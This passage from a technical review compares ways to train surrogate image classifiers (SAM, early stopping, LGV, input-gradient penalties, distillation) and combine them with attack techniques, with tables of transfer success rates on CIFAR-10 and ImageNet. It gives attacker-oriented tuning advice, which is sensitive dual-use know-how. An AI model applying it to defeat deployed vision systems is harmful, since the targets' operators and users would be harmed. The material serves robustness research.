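An older explanation of early stopping is based on the order in which a network learns features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) distinguished robust features, which still predict the class after a small worst-case change to the image, from non-robust features, which predict it on clean images but can be reversed by a small change. Different networks tend to learn similar non-robust features, so an attack that exploits them can transfer. In 2021, Benz, Nitin and others proposed that networks mainly learn robust features first and non-robust ones later, which would make an early version of the network the better surrogate.

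*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* also supplied modified versions of CIFAR-10 that can test this idea. Each altered picture starts as a training picture, is changed until a trained network's internal representation of it matches that of a second picture, and then takes the second picture's label. This process should transfer mostly robust features to the altered picture if the network was adversarially trained, and mostly non-robust features if it was trained ordinarily.

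Gubri and colleagues trained one surrogate on the robust dataset and one on the non-robust dataset. Transfer from both peaked around the learning-rate cuts and then declined, as it does with an ordinary surrogate. Under the 2021 proposal, transfer should have fallen during training for the robust surrogate and risen for the non-robust one. The researchers also used a surrogate trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 to attack targets trained on the robust dataset and on three non-robust ones, and the same early epoch was best against all four.

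A later result weakens part of this test. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found that the robust dataset still contains non-robust features. In their replication, a network trained normally on it had only 2.0% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. The "robust" surrogate may therefore have been largely an ordinary network, which would explain why it behaved like one.

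The non-robust results do not have this problem. A surrogate whose labels matched only non-robust features should not have gotten worse as it learned more of them, but it did. Networks may still learn robust features earlier, but that order can't be the main reason early stopping works.

Another finding is evidence that networks start to share weaknesses early in training. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) compared two networks with different random starting weights. Their adversarial directions began to align within the first few training steps, before either network's accuracy had improved.

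### Success and training cost

If sharp solutions make poor surrogates, an optimizer that avoids them should produce better surrogates than stopping SGD at the right time. Gubri and colleagues compared seven ways of training a ResNet-50 surrogate. The table gives the average success rate over ten targets at 4/255, in percent, and the number of forward and backward passes in training, as a multiple of the number for full SGD training.

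| Recipe | ImageNet, success | ImageNet, cost | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, fully trained | 17.8 | 1 | 56.1 | 1 |
| SGD, stopped early | 20.0 | 0.77 | 70.2 | 0.36 |
| SWA (weight averaging) | 20.8 | 1 | 60.3 | 1 |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.7 | 4 | 62.5 | 8 |
| Large-radius SAM | 48.8 | 2 | 85.5 | 2 |
| Large-radius AGSAM (adaptive variant) | 53.1 | 2 | 85.7 | 2 |
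| Large-radius LookSAM (cheaper variant) | 34.9 | 1.23 | 77.5 | 1.22 |

Early stopping gained 14 points on CIFAR-10 and cut training by almost two thirds there, but it gained only 2 points on ImageNet. SWA, which here averaged the weights from the last quarter of training, helped a little on both datasets. SWA stays in the region of the loss surface that SGD has already reached, whereas SAM can end up in a different one.

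Averaging weights works better when they are further apart. In the 2023 version of *Going Further*, the single-model form of LGV, a surrogate that averages the weights from ten extra epochs at a high learning rate, reached about 39% on the same ImageNet targets.

Slight adversarial training was nearly as good as the best recipe on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it did worse than early stopping and took about 22 times as much compute. It needs so much compute because every training step includes an attack, which takes three steps on ImageNet and seven on CIFAR-10.

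Tuning partly explains why SAM and slight adversarial training rank differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The researchers chose SAM's radius on CIFAR-10, using separate target models, and kept it unchanged for ImageNet. For slight adversarial training, they used an earlier study's settings on CIFAR-10 and its trained model on ImageNet. SAM therefore had a tuning advantage on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. The adversarial training budgets were also very small (a Euclidean length of 0.025 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on ImageNet), and a different budget might have done better.

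The attack budget matters as well. These are the averages over the ten ImageNet targets, calculated from the separate results that Gubri and colleagues give for each target:

| Recipe | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, fully trained | 7.3 | 17.7 | 35.4 |
| Slight adversarial training | 17.9 | 49.9 | 76.6 |
| Large-radius SAM | 25.2 | 48.7 | 69.0 |

SAM is clearly better at the smallest budget, and adversarial training is clearly better at the largest. On CIFAR-10, slight adversarial training was worse than ordinary SGD at 2/255 but better at 8/255. This fits the earlier finding that smoothness with respect to the image helps when the attack can change the image more. At 4/255, the ImageNet averages are close and each recipe was better against five of the ten targets, so a different selection of targets could easily change the order.

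The cost column also leaves out the work of choosing settings. The researchers selected the stopping epoch by attacking a separate set of target models with the surrogate from every training epoch. An attacker who had to train those models would lose the savings from early stopping. They could instead stop a few epochs after a learning-rate cut, which should be close to the best epoch. SAM avoids the problem because its transfer kept rising or stayed level through the end of training.

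### The radius and variants of SAM

The usual value of SAM's radius $\rho$ is 0.05. In the 2023 version, Gubri and colleagues reported a full sweep on CIFAR-10, with average success on nine targets at 4/255:

| Radius $\rho$ | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (SGD) | 56.6 |
| 0.05 | 79.7 |
| 0.1 | 83.1 |
| 0.2 | 81.1 |
| 0.3 | 85.4 |
| 0.4 | 85.9 |
| 0.5 | 85.1 |
| 0.6 | 80.4 |
| 0.7 | 80.9 |
| 0.8 | 64.2 |
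| 1.0 | 64.4 |

Most of SAM's gain on CIFAR-10 comes with the usual radius, which adds 23 points to SGD's success rate. The best radius adds another 6. An attacker does not need to tune the radius precisely, since success varies by less than a point between 0.3 and 0.5. (The 2024 version gives the large radius as 0.3 in the main text and 0.4 in an appendix, which should therefore make little difference.) Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 surrogates, trained with a radius of 0.1, were probably not far below the best that SAM can do there.

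The large radius seems to matter more on ImageNet. With the usual radius, SAM raised a ResNet-18 surrogate's average success from 13.3% to 18.7%, while large-radius SAM raised a ResNet-50's from 17.8% to 48.8%. The surrogates also differ in architecture, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the radius.

The usual radius gave better clean accuracy than the large one. The ResNet-18 surrogate classified 69.8% of ImageNet test images correctly after SGD, 70.3% after SAM with the usual radius and 67.9% after SAM with the large radius. The corresponding figures for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 were 94.5%, 95.3% and 94.6%. Tuning SAM for clean accuracy therefore selects a radius that is too small for transfer. The results also mean that a better fit to the data does not explain why large-radius SAM transfers better.

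Another possible reason is that a SAM surrogate has fewer quirks for an attack to exploit, so the attack has to rely more on weaknesses that other networks share. Crawford and colleagues attacked one network and measured how much the altered images changed the outputs of four others, trained identically from different random seeds. Some attacks barely affected the other four, so they exploited quirks of one particular set of weights. SAM specifically protected networks against this kind of attack. However, Crawford and colleagues studied SAM as a defence and did not test it on surrogates.

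The variants of SAM are fairly similar. ASAM scales the neighbourhood to the size of each weight, so its radius has to be about ten times larger. GSAM uses only part of the gradient from SAM's uphill step, and AGSAM combines ASAM and GSAM. At a large radius on CIFAR-10, ASAM reached 86.2% in the 2023 version, plain SAM 85.9%, AGSAM 84.6% and GSAM 83.5%. In the 2024 version, AGSAM was 0.2 points ahead of plain SAM, so their order on CIFAR-10 is probably noise. AGSAM has a larger lead on ImageNet, 4 points, but the researchers describe repeated training runs only for CIFAR-10.

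After three epochs of ordinary SAM, LookSAM computes SAM's extra gradient only once every five steps. On ImageNet, this gave just over half of large-radius SAM's gain with less than a quarter of its extra computation. A larger radius barely improved LookSAM on CIFAR-10, perhaps because a large neighbourhood needs more frequent updates.

### Weight decay

SAM and weight decay both restrict which solutions the network can reach. To test whether any strong restriction would improve transfer, Gubri and colleagues trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 surrogates on CIFAR-10 with seven values of weight decay, from 0.000005 to 0.005. For the two larger networks, the best value was 0.0005, the same as they had used for the targets. ResNet-18 did better with less, possibly because a small network needs more freedom to imitate larger ones. None of the three surrogates benefited from more weight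 decay than the targets had.

Each setting had only one surrogate, so small differences mean little, but the match with the targets makes sense if similar training produces similar gradients. Zimmer and Karame varied the target's weight decay instead. With values from 0.00008 to 0.004, the target kept at most 1% accuracy on transferred examples. It kept 11% at 0.01 and as much as 41% at 0.000004, although its clean accuracy was also lower at both settings. An attacker who does not know how the target was trained should therefore start with a standard weight decay and focus on tuning SAM's radius.

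## Combining training recipes: which add up and which interfere

SAM was the best single recipe on CIFAR-10 and JR was the best on ImageNette, but training a surrogate with both may not improve transfer further, because a second recipe can repeat the first one's effect or undo it. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier large study of commercial image-recognition services, which concluded that surrogate choices interact so chaotically that only trial and error works. They thought it possible to do better, so they picked two pairs of recipes by measuring smoothness and gradient similarity, then tested them.

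### A scale for judging combinations

Two recipes are additive if each helps as much when combined with the other as it does alone. They are redundant if the combination only matches the better of the two, and they interfere if it does worse. If the result falls between additive and redundant, the recipes partly overlap.

Percentage points are a poor way to check whether the gains from two recipes add up. Against ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, JR alone raised the success rate from 79.9% to 94.1%, and SAM alone raised it to 97.5%. Adding both gains to the standard surrogate's rate would give 111.7%. A small gain in points can also be a large improvement when the rate is near 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failed attacks, while going from 50% to 51% cuts it by only 2%.

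Odds avoid both problems. They are the number of successes per failure, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4. If a recipe multiplies the odds by some factor, a second, independent recipe should multiply them again, and the result can never pass 100%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With $p$ for the success rate, the log-odds are

$$z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and recipes A and B are fully additive if

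$$z_{AB}=z_0+(z_A-z_0)+(z_B-z_0),$$

where $z_0$ belongs to the standard surrogate. Here are the figures for SAM and JR against ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 at 4/255:

| Surrogate | Success (%) | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 54.3 | 1.19 | 0.17 |
| JR | 74.2 | 2.88 | 1.06 |
| SAM | 76.1 | 3.18 | 1.16 |
| SAM+JR, if fully additive | 88.5 | 7.71 | 2.04 |
| SAM+JR, measured | 83.1 | 4.92 | 1.59 |

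JR raises the log-odds by 0.88 when used alone and by 0.43 when added to SAM, so the two recipes' effects partly overlap.

The additive level depends on the scale. If each recipe instead removed a fixed share of the remaining failures, the additive level would be 86.5%, still above the measured 83.1%. Interference does not depend on the scale, because detecting it only requires comparing the combination with each recipe alone. Log-odds are also unreliable very close to 0% or 100%. For example, a change from 99.8% to 99.9% doubles the odds but may only reflect noise.

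### SAM with JR

Zhang and colleagues chose their pairs from the comparison of gradients within one architecture, without using the target models. In that comparison, IR, JR and adversarial training aligned well with one another, probably because all three act directly on the input. SAM had stood out there, and the input penalties gave the smoothest surrogates, so SAM and an input penalty looked complementary.

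The researchers extend this to targets with other architectures using the triangle inequality: the angle between two networks' gradients cannot exceed the sum of the angles from each to a third network. This guarantees very little here because the gradients of a standard ResNet18 and a standard VGG16 are about 82 degrees apart. If a surrogate's gradient is more than 8 degrees from that ResNet18's, it could be at a right angle to VGG16's and therefore useless against VGG16. Direct measurements against VGG16 support the choice better. SAM+JR raised the cosine similarity by 0.078, compared with 0.055 for SAM and 0.044 for JR.

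The transfer results were also good. The next table gives success rates at 4/255 in percent, with the additive level calculated from the log-odds.

| Target | Standard | JR | SAM | If fully additive | SAM+JR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 54.3 | 74.2 | 76.1 | 88.5 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 42.3 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 82.5 | 70.1 |
| CIFAR-10, InceptionV3 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 74.5 | 87.0 | 79.4 |
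| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 70.7 | 84.1 | 88.5 | 94.4 | 91.5 |
| ImageNette, VGG16 | 11.2 | 26.3 | 22.8 | 45.5 | 32.7 |
| ImageNette, DenseNet121 | 17.5 | 37.3 | 29.7 | 54.2 | 46.3 |
| ImageNette, MobileNetV2 | 7.6 | 21.7 | 12.8 | 33.1 | 28.1 |
| ImageNette, Xception | 8.7 | 20.5 | 12.8 | 28.4 | 24.9 |

SAM+JR beat both SAM and JR alone against all eight targets, but its gain was smaller than the sum of their separate gains. The shortfall is clear on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, it is about as large as the error bars against MobileNetV2 and Xception, so the gains could be fully additive for those two targets. Across all 48 comparisons, which include larger budgets and targeted attacks, SAM+JR never did worse than SAM or JR alone.

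SAM+JR's advantage over SAM is less certain with a different attack, AutoAttack. At 4/255, SAM+JR led SAM on CIFAR-10 by only 1.6 to 3.8 points, and the error bars on the SAM results were 5.8 to 8.8 points. On ImageNette, SAM+JR still led JR by 6 to 10 points, more than its error bars.

On CIFAR-10, part of the gain may also come from regularizing the surrogate more strongly. A SAM radius larger than the 0.1 used here might provide some of the same gain as JR. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Gubri and colleagues tested JR together with large-radius SAM.

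### Why SAM and IR can interfere

IR was not interchangeable with JR on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, although both penalize an input gradient. SAM+IR reached 64.7% against ResNet50, far below the 76.1% of SAM alone. Against DenseNet121 it reached 65.4%, below both SAM alone (88.5%) and the standard surrogate (70.7%).

SAM+IR did worse against DenseNet121 than the effect of IR alone would predict. IR alone also did worse than standard training, at 63.7%, but if it had reduced the odds of success by the same factor when added to SAM, the pair would have reached 84.8%. Against all four targets, SAM+IR was within 3 points of IR alone, so adding SAM to IR made little difference.

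At larger budgets, the same two recipes worked well together. These are the success rates of targeted attacks against ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Budget | Standard | IR | SAM | If fully additive | SAM+IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 18.3 | 25.7 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 28.6 |
| 8/255 | 39.4 | 70.8 | 74.7 | 91.7 | 81.8 |
| 16/255 | 55.7 | 89.9 | 92.3 | 98.8 | 99.2 |

The pair interferes at the smallest budget, its gains partly overlap at the middle one, and they roughly add up at the largest. Results against the other three targets were also within half a point of the additive level at 16/255. In untargeted attacks at 8/255, SAM+IR ranked second or third among all recipes against every CIFAR-10 target.

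On ImageNette, Zhang and colleagues found no interference in untargeted attacks, even at 4/255, where SAM+IR came second only to SAM+JR against all four targets. At 8/255, SAM+IR was the best recipe against MobileNetV2 (78.5%) and Xception (68.9%), but the error bars on those results were about 10 points, so its lead over SAM+JR is uncertain.

Gradient similarity may explain the results at small budgets. SAM+IR raised the similarity to VGG16 by only 0.012, so adding IR removed most of SAM's gain in similarity, whereas adding JR increased that gain. Losing similarity should reduce transfer most at small budgets, where similarity matters most. SAM+IR presumably keeps most of the smoothness that IR provides, which would help it at larger budgets and perhaps on ImageNette's larger images.

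This explanation is partly conjecture. The similarity figures cover only one surrogate architecture and one target architecture on CIFAR-10, and they don't explain why IR removes SAM's benefit while JR preserves it. The strength of the penalties may explain the difference. The surrogate trained with IR alone used the middle of the five strengths tested, and the one trained with JR alone used the second weakest. If the combinations used the same settings, IR may have been strong enough to cancel SAM's effect.

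Clean accuracy is consistent with this idea. SAM+IR classified 92.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, almost the same as IR alone (92.8%), while SAM+JR matched SAM alone at 95.2%. A weaker IR penalty might therefore have avoided the interference, but Zhang and colleagues report only one version of each combination, so their results cannot show whether it would have.

### LGV from different starting surrogates

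LGV (large geometric vicinity) can be applied after any of these recipes because it starts with a surrogate that is already trained. *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in two stages.

The attacker first trains the surrogate for another 5 to 10 epochs using SGD with a high, constant learning rate. The experiments with ResNet-50 surrogates used half the initial learning rate of ordinary training. These large steps move the network out of the region where training had settled. The attacker saves the weights four times per epoch, which gives 20 to 40 models.

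The attacker then shuffles the saved models and runs I-FGSM, computing each step's gradient on a different one. If the attack has more steps than there are models, it cycles through them again. Each step uses only one model, so the attack takes about as much computation as an attack on a single surrogate.

The experiments separate two sources of LGV's benefit. The average success rates over eight ImageNet targets, calculated from the results for each target, were:

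| Surrogate | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| One trained network | 23.1 |
| The same network with random noise added to its weights | 31.4 |
| One network with the average of the LGV weights | 50.3 |
| That averaged network with random noise added to its weights | 55.8 |
| The full set of LGV models | 70.9 |

Averaging LGV's weights gives a single network, so the gain from averaging comes from moving to a better region of the weights. The rest of LGV's gain comes from attacking many models in that region, and adding random noise to the averaged network recovers only a small part of this remainder. Gubri and colleagues found that LGV reaches a flatter region, which SAM also aims for. LGV and SAM should therefore overlap in the gain from reaching a better region, though SAM does not supply a varied set of models.

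Zhang and colleagues applied LGV to three CIFAR-10 surrogates and fine-tuned each with three methods. The table gives the success rates of targeted attacks on DenseNet121 at 4/255, in percent.

| Starting surrogate | No LGV | LGV with SGD | LGV with SAM | LGV with SAM+JR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 36.4 | 53.4 | 65.7 | 68.1 |
| SAM | 55.8 | 51.3 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| SAM+JR | 64.5 | 60.2 | 67.6 | 70.0 |

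The original LGV, which uses SGD, helped the standard surrogate but lowered the success rates of the SAM and SAM+JR surrogates in all 16 comparisons for each, covering four targets, two budgets, and untargeted and targeted attacks. Against ResNet50 at 4/255, for example, it reduced the SAM+JR surrogate's untargeted success rate from 81.2% to 73.8%. Fine-tuning with SAM instead of SGD improved the SAM surrogate in all 16 comparisons and the SAM+JR surrogate in 15, though the SAM+JR gains were often only one or two percentage points.

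The researchers conclude that SAM finds regions that are good for transfer and that SGD at a high learning rate leaves them. They also infer that a wide spread of models is not enough if each one is a poor surrogate, because the single SAM+JR network beat the whole set of models that LGV with SGD produced from the standard surrogate.

The last two columns of the table suggest that an attacker who already has an ordinary trained network may not need to retrain it from scratch with SAM. A standard surrogate fine-tuned with SAM reached 65.7%, compared with 55.8% for a single surrogate trained with SAM from the start. Starting LGV with a SAM surrogate gave no further improvement.

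Gubri and colleagues tested the same combination on ImageNet in *Going Further*, using large-radius SAM and fine-tuning only with SGD. These are their average success rates over ten targets, in percent, with the additive level again calculated from the log-odds:

| Surrogate | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 7.3 | 17.8 | 35.4 |
| Large-radius SAM | 25.2 | 48.8 | 69.0 |
| LGV from SGD | 24.8 | 53.5 | 72.1 |
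| LGV from large-radius SAM | 25.2 | 54.7 | 73.7 |
| LGV and large-radius SAM, if fully additive | 58.5 | 83.5 | 91.3 |

Large-radius SAM and LGV are almost completely redundant at 4/255, where SAM raised the success rate by 31 points without LGV but by only 1.2 points with it. At 2/255, adding LGV to the SAM surrogate did not raise its average success rate.

Starting LGV from the SAM surrogate instead of the SGD surrogate has opposite effects on different targets, which the averages do not show. At 4/255, it lowered success against ResNet-50 from 93.3% to 88.7%, but raised it from 64.4% to 70.3% against VGG19 and from 49.3% to 56.8% against Inception v1. At 2/255, LGV from the SAM surrogate reached 50.7% against ResNet-50, less than either SAM alone (53.3%) or LGV from the SGD surrogate (59.8%), so the two methods interfered. Starting from SAM therefore seems to reduce success against networks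 like the surrogate and increase it against some different ones.

LGV with SGD made the SAM surrogate worse on CIFAR-10 but slightly better on average on ImageNet. Both changes make sense if LGV's final result depends more on the fine-tuning than on the starting surrogate. In the CIFAR-10 table, LGV with SGD reached 53.4% from the standard surrogate and 51.3% from the SAM surrogate. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reached 53.5% and 54.7%, respectively. SAM alone was above this level on CIFAR-10 and below it on ImageNet. The SAM+JR surrogate fits this explanation less well, since it kept some of its advantage after fine-tuning with SGD.

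Gubri and colleagues also suspected a conflict between SAM training and fine-tuning with SGD, and suggested adapting LGV to SAM. The CIFAR-10 results support that idea, but neither study tested it on the full ImageNet dataset.

### Surrogates trained by several teachers

Knowledge distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of larger trained networks, the teachers. A student with several teachers might learn what they have in common, so an attack on it might work on many models. *Teach Me to Trick* (Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri, 2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 student, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 teachers, and a GoogLeNet target.

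They trained the student in two ways, either switching teachers every four epochs or matching both teachers at once. The student's loss was

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{hard}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{soft}},$$

where $L_{\text{soft}}$ measures the mismatch with the teachers and $L_{\text{hard}}$ measures the error on the true labels. A temperature $\tau$ divides the teacher's logits before they become probabilities, so a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes.

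In a small test of how training choices interact, the researchers tried each combination of two temperatures and two label weights, then repeated the experiment at a lower learning rate. The table gives PGD's success rates in percent.

| Teachers, learning rate | τ = 1, α = 0 | τ = 1, α = 0.3 | τ = 5, α = 0 | τ = 5, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating, 0.01 | 94 | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| Joint, 0.01 | 93 | 93 | 90 | 88 |
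| Alternating, 0.001 | 90 | 88 | 83 | 85 |
| Joint, 0.001 | 90 | 88 | 89 | 86 |

The higher temperature lowered the success rate in all eight comparisons. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that very soft outputs hide the boundaries between classes. The effect resembles that of label smoothing, which reduced transfer too, but this parallel is conjecture because nobody measured the students' gradient similarity.

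The evidence for including the true labels is much weaker. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the labels significantly improve transfer, but at the lower learning rate, including them reduced PGD's success in three of four comparisons. With a one-step attack on the students with alternating teachers, labels at the higher learning rate raised success from 74% to 78% at the low temperature and reduced it from 71% to 68% at the high one. At the lower learning rate, they slightly reduced success at both temperatures, so the apparent interaction between labels and temperature may well be noise. The researchers trained each student with only two random seeds and reported the one with the better validation accuracy.

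The experiment also has no ResNet-18 trained on the labels alone, so it cannot show that distillation improves a surrogate. The best student reached 95% with PGD, compared with 96% for an attack on both teachers together. Crafting 10,000 examples took 33 seconds with the student and 201 with the teachers, but any network as small as the student would have been faster to attack than the two teachers. The researchers selected the best student by its success against the target. They also used much larger perturbations than the other benchmarks, with a typical change of about 25 on the 0–255 scale. Most surrogates succeed at that size, so differences between them are hard to see.

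### Pairs without a direct test

Zhang et al. and Gubri et al. studied twelve training choices individually but tested only a few of the 66 possible pairs. Besides SAM+JR and SAM+IR, they tested SAM with weight averaging, which beat weight averaging alone. Early stopping is of little use with a SAM surrogate, since the surrogate's transfer did not decline late in training.

Neither group combined SAM with Mixup, CutMix, Cutout or label smoothing. This gap matters because many public models use such augmentations. If the effects of SAM and the weakest Mixup setting added up, a surrogate trained with both would reach about 59% against ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, slightly better than standard training (54.3%) but much worse than SAM alone. This estimate is rough, since the same calculation overestimates SAM+IR by 17 points.

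Combining two input penalties, such as IR and JR, would probably be largely redundant. IR and JR surrogates have similar gradients, and Zhang and colleagues prove that driving JR's penalty to zero also drives IR's to zero. Slight adversarial training also smooths the surrogate, so it may overlap with both.

The effect of combining SAM with slight adversarial training is harder to predict. Crawford and colleagues argue that the two methods protect a network in different ways, and on ImageNet each produced more transferable adversarial examples than the other at some attack budgets. Their benefits could therefore partly add up, but the methods could also interfere at small budgets, as SAM and IR did on CIFAR-10.

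## Combining a better surrogate with a better attack algorithm

An attacker who has trained a better surrogate can also run a stronger attack on it, for example by adding momentum or random resizing. Researchers developed most of these additions on ordinary surrogates, so they may not help as much on a surrogate trained for transfer.

### Nine attack techniques on a SAM surrogate

Gubri and colleagues ran nine techniques on two ResNet-50 surrogates for ImageNet, one trained with ordinary SGD and one with large-radius SAM. Each cell gives the average success rate (%) over ten targets, first for the SGD surrogate and then for the SAM surrogate.

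| Technique | What it changes | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (I-FGSM) | – | 7.3 / 25.2 | 17.8 / 48.8 | 35.4 / 69.0 |
| Input diversity (DI) | Randomly resizes and pads the image | 22.1 / 42.0 | 47.0 / 72.5 | 69.4 / 86.9 |
| Scale invariance | Uses five copies of the image at different brightness | 10.8 / 28.8 | 26.9 / 56.7 | 49.9 / 77.2 |
| Variance tuning | Smooths the gradient using nearby images | 10.5 / 31.9 | 24.9 / 59.4 | 43.0 / 78.5 |
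| Momentum | Adds up past gradients | 12.3 / 32.0 | 26.8 / 59.6 | 46.3 / 78.3 |
| Nesterov momentum | Takes the gradient a step ahead | 8.3 / 20.6 | 22.3 / 46.5 | 43.9 / 70.5 |
| RAP | Takes the gradient at the nearby image where the attack works worst | 11.5 / 30.1 | 26.2 / 56.2 | 42.8 / 74.7 |
| Ghost networks | Randomly perturbs the surrogate's connections | 12.9 / 28.8 | 27.8 / 52.8 | 46.5 / 71.0 |
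| SGM | Favours gradients that pass through skip connections | 11.7 / 24.3 | 29.3 / 51.5 | 55.6 / 76.2 |
| LGV | Attacks many fine-tuned versions of the surrogate | 24.8 / 25.2 | 53.5 / 54.7 | 72.1 / 73.7 |

SAM improved all nine techniques at every budget, by 0.4 points (LGV at 2/255) to 35.5 points (variance tuning at 8/255). DI on the SAM surrogate was the best combination at every budget.

The reverse does not always hold, because some attack techniques lowered the SAM surrogate's success rate. At 4/255, Nesterov momentum raised the SGD surrogate's success rate but lowered the SAM surrogate's from 48.8% to 46.5%. SGM also slightly lowered the SAM surrogate's success rate at 2/255.

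The log-odds test can show whether the gains are additive. Gubri and colleagues used the same surrogates, targets and 50-step I-FGSM attack for the baseline and the grid, so the first row is a fair starting point. Applied to the averages at 4/255, the test predicts 59.3% for SAM with variance tuning, and the measured figure is 59.4%. For SAM with DI it predicts 79.6%, but the measured figure is 72.5%, which suggests that the gains from SAM and DI overlap.

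However, the shortfall for DI comes from averaging over very different targets. With plain I-FGSM, the SAM surrogate fools the ResNet-50 target 85.7% of the time and a vision transformer only 4.0% of the time. Success against ResNet-50 has little room to rise, and even doubling the odds against the transformer adds only about 4 points. The average therefore can't rise as much as the formula suggests. Calculating the additive level for each target first and then averaging gives a fairer comparison:

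| Technique with SAM, at 4/255 | If fully additive (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Input diversity (DI) | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Variance tuning | 56.5 | 59.4 |
| Momentum | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Scale invariance | 58.6 | 56.7 |
| RAP | 58.2 | 56.2 |
| Ghost networks | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Nesterov momentum | 53.6 | 46.5 |
| SGM | 61.0 | 51.5 |
| LGV | 73.6 | 54.7 |

SAM and DI are fully additive by this measure. (The correction also lowers LGV's additive level from the 83.5% given earlier, but LGV and SAM still overlap almost completely.)

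The techniques that come within 3 points of the additive level all change the image at which the attack computes its gradient, or how it combines gradients. Ghost networks, SGM and LGV change the surrogate network or how gradients pass through it, and they fall 5 to 19 points short of that level. SAM also changes the network, so it may already provide part of their benefit. Nesterov momentum does not fit this pattern, which may be partly due to its settings. It multiplied the running sum by 0.6 at each step, while ordinary momentum used a factor of 1.2.

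Each recipe had only one ImageNet surrogate, so differences of 2 or 3 points mean little. The contribution of variance tuning is also unclear, because it was designed to be added to momentum and Gubri and colleagues do not say whether their version includes momentum. If it does, variance tuning added nothing to the SAM surrogate, since momentum alone reached 59.6%.

How well the methods combine also depends on the attack budget. At 2/255, SAM with DI reached 42.0%, clearly below the additive level of 50.3%. At 8/255, it reached 86.9%, slightly above the additive level of 84.8%. SAM and IR also combined better at large budgets than at small ones.

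On CIFAR-10, the gains from momentum and SAM were roughly additive too. In targeted attacks on DenseNet121 at a budget of 4/255, Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 36.4% with neither, 46.0% with momentum, 55.8% with SAM and 69.6% with both. If the gains were exactly additive, using both would have given 65.3%. In untargeted attacks at the same budget, adding DI to momentum improved the SAM surrogate's results by only 0.1 to 5.1 points.

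### SAM and input diversity on vision transformers

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of standard and SAM versions of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 also covered ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, and a stronger attack. The researchers attacked the same six convolutional targets, two of them adversarially trained, at 16/255 with either plain PGD or DI with momentum. The average success rates, in percent, were:

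| Surrogate | PGD | DI with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, standard | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16, SAM | 60.6 | 88.0 |
| ViT-B/32, standard | 39.3 | 65.8 |
| ViT-B/32, SAM | 55.0 | 73.3 |

For ViT-B/16, the SAM version kept a lead of 14 to 36 points under the stronger attack, depending on the target. The largest gain was against an adversarially trained network, where success rose from 43.8% to 79.9%. If the gains from the better surrogate and the better attack had simply added up, success would have been 58.2%, so the two improvements seem to reinforce each other.

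The results for ViT-B/32 were much less consistent. Against one ordinarily trained target, the SAM version led by 14 points under PGD (34.0% vs. 19.6%) but by only half a point under DI with momentum (48.9% vs. 48.4%). Against another, its lead shrank from 15 points to 1. It still led by 11 to 18 points against the two adversarially trained targets.

SAM may not account for all of this, since the SAM versions also lacked the pre-training and strong augmentation used for the standard versions. The experiment shows that a stronger attack can preserve or remove a surrogate's lead, but not how SAM itself interacts with DI.

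### Input diversity reverses on robust surrogates

The clearest case of a useful attack technique becoming harmful is DI on adversarially trained surrogates. *The Scissors Effect* compared a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at 4/255, using a ten-step momentum attack with a budget of 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images. These are the success rates without and with DI, in percent:

| Surrogate | InceptionV3 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B | Average |
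|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.9 → 66.5 | 34.9 → 49.2 | 40.9 → 54.1 | 48.3 → 64.6 | 44.0 → 58.6 |
| Adversarially trained | 86.0 → 80.9 | 82.3 → 75.5 | 68.6 → 55.5 | 66.9 → 50.7 | 76.0 → 65.7 |

DI raised the standard surrogate's average success by 14.6 points and lowered the robust one's by 10.3. As the probability of resizing increased from 0 to 1, success rose steadily for the standard surrogate and fell steadily for the robust one, so no intermediate setting suited both.

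At this budget, the robust surrogate still outperformed the standard one when the attack used DI. At 4/255, the robust surrogate was slightly ahead without DI (34.9% vs. 32.5%), but the standard surrogate was far ahead with it (47.1% vs. 32.0%). The best surrogate in a benchmark that uses only one attack could therefore be the wrong choice for an attacker who plans to use a different attack.

Adding DI to ten attack algorithms aimed at Swin-B lowered success for all ten with the robust surrogate and raised it for nine with the standard one. Most of these effects were small, and only four of the ten with each surrogate were clearly different from zero. Against ConvNeXt-B, DI clearly lowered success with the robust surrogate for nine of the ten.

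The reversal is weaker on small images. On CIFAR-10, applying DI half the time raised success by 2 to 4 points for four standard surrogates and lowered it by about 4 points for two robust ones. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size, DI changed success by at most 1.5 points at its default setting.

### How much adversarial training it takes

To find out how robust a surrogate has to be before DI hurts, the researchers used six ResNet-50 models that differ only in their adversarial training budget. These are the success rates against Swin-B, in percent:

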